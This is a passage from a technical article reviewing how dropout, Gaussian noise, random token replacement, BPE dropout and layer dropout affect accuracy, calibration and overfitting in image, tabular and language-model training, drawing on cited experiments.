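Dropout improved accuracy in all three cases, but it made calibration much worse on images unlike the training set, though on SVHN it more than halved the calibration error on both ordinary and corrupted images. Good calibration on ordinary test data does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar inputs, so anyone who needs reliable confidence scores on such inputs should test calibration on them.

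Training with strong Gaussian noise helps when the test inputs contain similar noise, but it often lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, trained networks on Fashion-MNIST images with added noise of standard deviation 0.4. These networks performed well on test images with noise of the same strength but were significantly less accurate on clean images.

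Their own method feeds random numbers into the network through a separate input node with trainable weights. It was about as robust at that noise level and lost little accuracy on clean images. They attribute the difference to those weights, which the network can shrink when the noise interferes, whereas noise mixed into the images is always present.

Training at the test noise level is not always best, even when that level is known. Mignacco and Mori studied small networks that remove noise from images of the digits 0 and 1. Varying the noise level during training reduced the reconstruction error by up to 40% compared with keeping it at the test level. The best schedules for these digits first raised the noise and then lowered it towards the end.

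### Other kinds of data

The ranking of the methods is different for data other than images. For predicting numbers from tables of measurements, Ferianc and colleagues found Gaussian noise on the weights, activations or inputs the most useful, the reverse of the result on photographs. For text classification, dropout was among the best methods overall, although it worsened the results of one convolutional network that sorted news articles by topic.

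On tabular classification datasets, most methods barely changed the error but improved calibration. Dropout lowered the error from 15.5% to 14.8% on Adult, a census dataset, but raised it from 65.4% to 71.7% on Students, which is much smaller. This agrees with the small-dataset end of Srivastava and colleagues' curve, but these two datasets may differ in many ways besides size.

Settings also transferred less well between tabular regression datasets than between image datasets. Dropout strengths tuned on one image dataset generally worked on another, with exceptions, but Ferianc and colleagues recommend retuning for each tabular regression dataset. Settings transferred less reliably between architectures than between datasets.

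## Do large language models still benefit from dropout and noise?

Dropout no longer helps language models trained on each piece of text once, and in the most direct test it made them worse. When a model trains on the same text many times, dropout and related kinds of noise still help, usually slightly.

### A single pass leaves little to overfit

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, large models usually process most of their text only once.

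Let $L(w)$ be the expected loss on new text. If every mini-batch is new, it is independent of the current weights, so its gradient equals $\nabla L(w)$ on average. Its loss, measured just before the update, is an unbiased estimate of $L(w)$, so the expected generalisation gap is zero however large the network is. On a second pass, the weights already depend on the batch, so its loss tends to be lower than $L(w)$.

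Dropout replaces the average gradient $\nabla L$ with $\nabla(L+R)$, where $R$ is the dropout penalty. When the model trains on text it has not seen before, $L$ is the loss we want to minimise, and the penalty pulls the weights away from its minimum. Dropout can still help if it makes the final weights depend less on which sample of text the model saw. Real text collections contain duplicates, so the gap between training and test loss is rarely exactly zero, but D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap in their GPT-2 model.

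Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all from before 2021, used $q=0.9$. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) states that GPT-3 and the open-weight OPT models kept the older settings, and that PaLM used dropout only in fine-tuning. It adds that reports on LLaMA-style open-weight models no longer mention dropout, though this does not prove that their developers used none.

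### Pretraining with and without dropout

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT models, which fill in masked tokens, on 10 billion tokens of web text with $q=1$ and $q=0.9$. They also trained Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They trained these with no dropout, with dropout at $q=0.7$, or with early dropout, which they switched off after 35% of training.

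The models without dropout did best on every measure of ability. Both types had a lower loss on held-out text. The Pythia models also scored higher on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. After fine-tuning, the BERT models trained without dropout answered questions better on SQuAD and were marginally better on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning always used dropout, so only pretraining differed. On the larger Pythia model, averaged over three seeds, $q=0.85$ was better than $q=0.7$ but worse than no dropout.

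These runs are small. The larger Pythia model processed four passages of 2,048 tokens per step for at most 1.5 million steps, or about 12 billion tokens in total, fewer than nine per parameter. Elhoushi and colleagues treat 20 tokens per parameter as the efficient amount. A model that is still far from fitting its data benefits least from a regulariser, although training longer on new text would not create a generalisation gap either.

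Early dropout also did worse than no dropout, unlike in the image experiments of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023). The dropout phase may have been too long. Dropout helped the image networks for only about 1,000 steps, whereas one Pythia run kept it on for 77,821. A much shorter phase might do less harm.

Liu, Bauer and Manning also tested how easily they could change facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, which turns a fine-tuning gradient into a narrow change of the weights, succeeded more often on models pretrained without dropout, once it had trained for long enough. ReFT, which changes the model's internal activations, worked equally well on both. They attribute MEND's result to dropout making the network store several independent copies of a fact, so that a narrow edit misses some of them. This explanation fits the redundancy that the dropout penalty favours, but they did not locate the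 copies.

### Noisy labels on fresh text

Next-token prediction has inherently noisy labels, since "a cup of" may continue with "tea" or "coffee". Mori and Mignacco's theory holds that dropout can help on fresh data when labels are noisy, so it seems to predict that dropout would help language models.

The conflict mostly disappears when the learning rate is small. With two student units, one teacher unit and label noise of $\tau=1$, their formula favours dropout at the start of training only if $\eta$ exceeds about 0.21. Practitioners tune the learning rate for language models and usually reduce it during training, which already averages out much of the noise. The student in the theory also has one more unit than it needs, whereas language models of this size have no obvious spare capacity on fresh text.

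Theory and experiment still disagree somewhat about dropout later in training. The theory predicts that mild dropout, with $q$ of about 0.93, helps at small learning rates. Liu, Bauer and Manning tried nothing milder than 0.9 on BERT and 0.85 on Pythia, so they did not rule out a small benefit from weaker dropout.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, measured the harm from a different kind of noise on fresh data. They replaced each input token with probability $\rho$, drawing the replacement at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and left the targets unchanged. Part of their work used artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before, so the lowest possible loss is known exactly.

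The best response to this noise follows from Bayes' rule, like the label average for Gaussian input noise. Let $P_c$ be the true distribution of the next token after token $c$, and $\pi$ the overall token frequencies. The best prediction after seeing $c$ is

$$\alpha_c P_c+(1-\alpha_c)\,\pi,\qquad \alpha_c=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\pi(c)}{(1-\rho)\,\pi(c)+\rho/V},$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the probability that the token is genuine. If all tokens are equally common and $\rho=0.15$, then $\alpha_c=0.85$. A token that always has the same successor then gets a prediction of just over 85% for it, and the loss rises from zero to about 0.16. Where the next token does not depend on $c$, the noise costs nothing. The cost is therefore highest for predictable text.

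With abundant artificial text, replacement noise only did harm, raising the loss by 0.02 to 0.05, even though the labels were random and the data fresh. This supports the general argument, but Shin and Kim did not test dropout, so their result does not settle whether it helps.

### Repeated text brings overfitting back

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost by comparing repeated data with the same amount of fresh data. For a model with $N$ parameters that makes $E$ passes over $U$ different tokens, the extra loss in bits per byte of text was about

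$$0.02\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=\frac{(E-1)\,N}{U}.$$

A model with 100 million parameters trained on 500 million tokens loses about 0.016 after five passes and 0.066 after sixteen. Each token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as a token of fresh text, so a regulariser has little to fix when the data is repeated only a few times. Repetition starts to harm larger models after fewer passes. On a fixed billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

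Dropout regains some value here. Elhoushi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Xue, Fu and colleagues as evidence that it still helped language models when data were limited or repeated. A more recent example is qlabs-eng's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public competition to reach the lowest validation loss using only 100 million tokens. Its first baseline had 2.7 billion parameters, or 27 per token. Without enough regularisation, a model half that size did better. With very strong weight decay, the larger model did better, and dropout improved it further, although the competition's page does not give the size of that improvement. The baseline used $q=0.9$ and $\lambda=1.6$, whereas Shin and Kim's recipe used $\lambda=0.1$.

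Averaging the predictions of eight such models reduced the validation loss from 3.402 to 3.264. Dropout, which imitates an ensemble, therefore misses much of the benefit of a real one.

In Shin and Kim's experiments on real text, the effect of noise depended on the number of passes over the data. They trained a model with 336 million parameters on 7.4 million tokens of Korean or Japanese web text, with and without replacement at $\rho=0.15$, and shortened the learning-rate schedule to match each run. The table gives the reduction in the lowest validation loss, so a negative number means that noise raised the loss.

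| Passes over the text | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

After about 22 passes at a constant learning rate, the final loss was lower by 0.93 for Korean and 1.14 for Japanese, but by then both kinds of model were far past their best point. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss gives only the small gains in the table. The benefit was also smaller at 336 million parameters than at 134 million, so it may not carry over to much larger models.

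Replacement lowered the final loss on nine of ten text collections. The exception was a set of census records in a fixed format, the most repetitive of the ten. This agrees with the formula, in which replacement does the most harm when text is predictable.

Replacement reduced the harm that memorising did to predictions on new text, but it did not stop the models from memorising. On the artificial text, training loss was about the same or lower with replacement, and the models reproduced more 50-token passages of their training text word for word. Replacement is therefore a poor way to protect private training data.

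The experiments in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also favour random replacement, which gave the lowest validation loss of any single method, ahead of masking tokens and of changing the order or position of the tokens to predict. Combining different kinds of change lowered the loss further.

### Varying how words split into tokens

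Byte-pair encoding (BPE), a common way to split text into tokens, starts from small pieces and merges frequent pairs. BPE dropout skips some merges at random, so "lowest" may appear as "low" and "est" on one pass and as "lo", "w" and "est" on another. Unlike random replacement, this doesn't change the text.

Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, trained BERT models on small text collections in six languages, including Kiswahili and isiXhosa. They tested BPE dropout, skipping 5% of merges in pretraining and 10% in fine-tuning. Using it in both stages typically gave the best results, and the gain was largest with 100 megabytes of text. When the fine-tuning set was small, using it only in fine-tuning could be worse than not using it at all.

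These models repeated their data heavily. With 512 passages of up to 128 tokens per step, the models trained on one gigabyte of text made about 300 passes over it, and those trained on 100 megabytes made about 1,500. This agrees with Chai and Xiong, who found that splitting repeated text into different tokens helped only under heavy repetition. Splitting text this way also produces more tokens, which takes more computation. Nevertheless, Chai and Xiong note that the developers of the ERNIE models use BPE dropout in large-scale pretraining to reduce overfitting to frequent patterns.

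### Adapting a trained model to scarce data

Overfitting is also a risk when developers adapt a trained model to a small collection of specialised text. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) continued the pretraining of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 20 million tokens of specialised text mixed with general text. The smallest models made about 90 passes over the specialised text and the others about 30.

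Wang and colleagues compared weight decay, ordinary dropout on hidden activations, and NEFTune, a 2023 method by Jain, Chiang and colleagues that adds random noise to token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). The argument for Gaussian noise implies that NEFTune should penalise steep responses to the embeddings. Token dropout replaces the embeddings of some tokens with the average embedding. EntroDrop, Wang and colleagues' version, does this only to tokens that the original model predicts easily, and raises the dropout rate during training.

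| Method | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 8B | Code, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added regulariser | 44.5 | 54.1 | 50.6 | 29.0 |
| Weight decay | 44.7 | 54.5 | 51.6 | 30.7 |
| Dropout on activations | 45.0 | 54.1 | 51.4 | 30.7 |
| NEFTune | 44.9 | 54.3 | 50.9 | 29.9 |
| Random token dropout | 44.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 32.9 |
| EntroDrop | 45.5 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 33.0 |

The columns give average benchmark scores by subject and model size in billions of parameters. Most differences in maths are below one point, and Wang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, so the ranking is uncertain. The gains on code are larger, but random token dropout did almost as well there as EntroDrop. NEFTune beat the baseline by only 0.2 to 0.9 points. Its inventors designed it for training models to follow instructions, so this comparison tests how well it carries over to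 another task.

Unlike weight decay and NEFTune, ordinary dropout and EntroDrop kept the smallest model improving at maths after the baseline had begun to decline. But ordinary dropout could damage other skills. After training on code, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 13.5 for following instructions with ordinary dropout and 42.4 without it.

A lower validation loss did not guarantee better answers. In a separate test of EntroDrop, raising the maximum dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced the lowest validation loss from 0.689 to 0.670, but maths accuracy fell from 44.9% to 42.7%, below the 44.3% reached without EntroDrop.

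Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which freeze a large weight matrix $W$ and train a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. Dropout usually acts on the input of the correction only, so the layer computes $Wx+BA\tilde x$. For squared error in the layer's output, the variance calculation from linear regression gives a penalty of

$$\tfrac12\,\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j x_j^2\,|Ba_j|^2,$$

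where $a_j$ is column $j$ of $A$. The frozen weights do not appear, so dropout pulls the fine-tuned model back towards the pretrained one. This should help when the fine-tuning set is small enough to overfit and hurt when the task needs a large correction.

### Skipping whole layers

Layer dropout is another name for stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal, so the signal can pass a skipped layer unchanged:

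$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\frac{m_k}{q_k}\,f_k(h_k).$$

Here $f_k$ is the computation in layer $k$, $m_k$ is the layer's switch, and $q_k$ is its keep probability. Skipping a layer saves all of that layer's computation, whereas ordinary dropout saves almost none in practice.

In September 2026, Elhoushi and colleagues reported more than 2,400 training runs with layer dropout on mostly fresh text, using 20 tokens per parameter in the main comparisons. The best results came from skipping later layers more often than earlier ones and reducing the skipping to zero by the end of training. Increasing the skipping over time was much worse, although increasing the dropout rate suits ordinary dropout in networks that overfit.

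The table shows their largest runs. Drafting speed-up is how much faster the model generates text when some of its layers propose tokens and the full model then checks them.

| Parameters | Training computation saved | Validation loss, without → with | Loss when skipping every other layer, without → with | Drafting speed-up, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 15% | 1.849 → 1.836 | 4.260 → 2.282 | 1.10× → 1.34× |
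| 3.9 billion | 20% | 1.732 → 1.745 | 6.446 → 2.129 | 1.02× → 1.54× |
| 8.2 billion | 25% | – → 1.663 | – → 1.991 | – → 1.55× |

Validation loss was slightly lower with layer dropout at 1.8 billion parameters and slightly higher at 3.9 billion. The largest model had no comparison run. At both sizes, the model with the higher validation loss did better on most benchmarks. At 1.8 billion, the model without dropout scored higher on nine of eleven benchmarks and tied on the other two, and at 3.9 billion, the dropout model scored higher on seven of the eleven.

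The large gains from layer dropout are in computation and in tolerance of missing layers. The dropout penalty explains the tolerance, because it favours networks that still predict well without any one layer. Elhoushi and colleagues recommend layer dropout for large-scale pretraining. Their evidence supports this for developers who want to train with less computation or generate text faster, but it gives little reason to expect better accuracy on new text.
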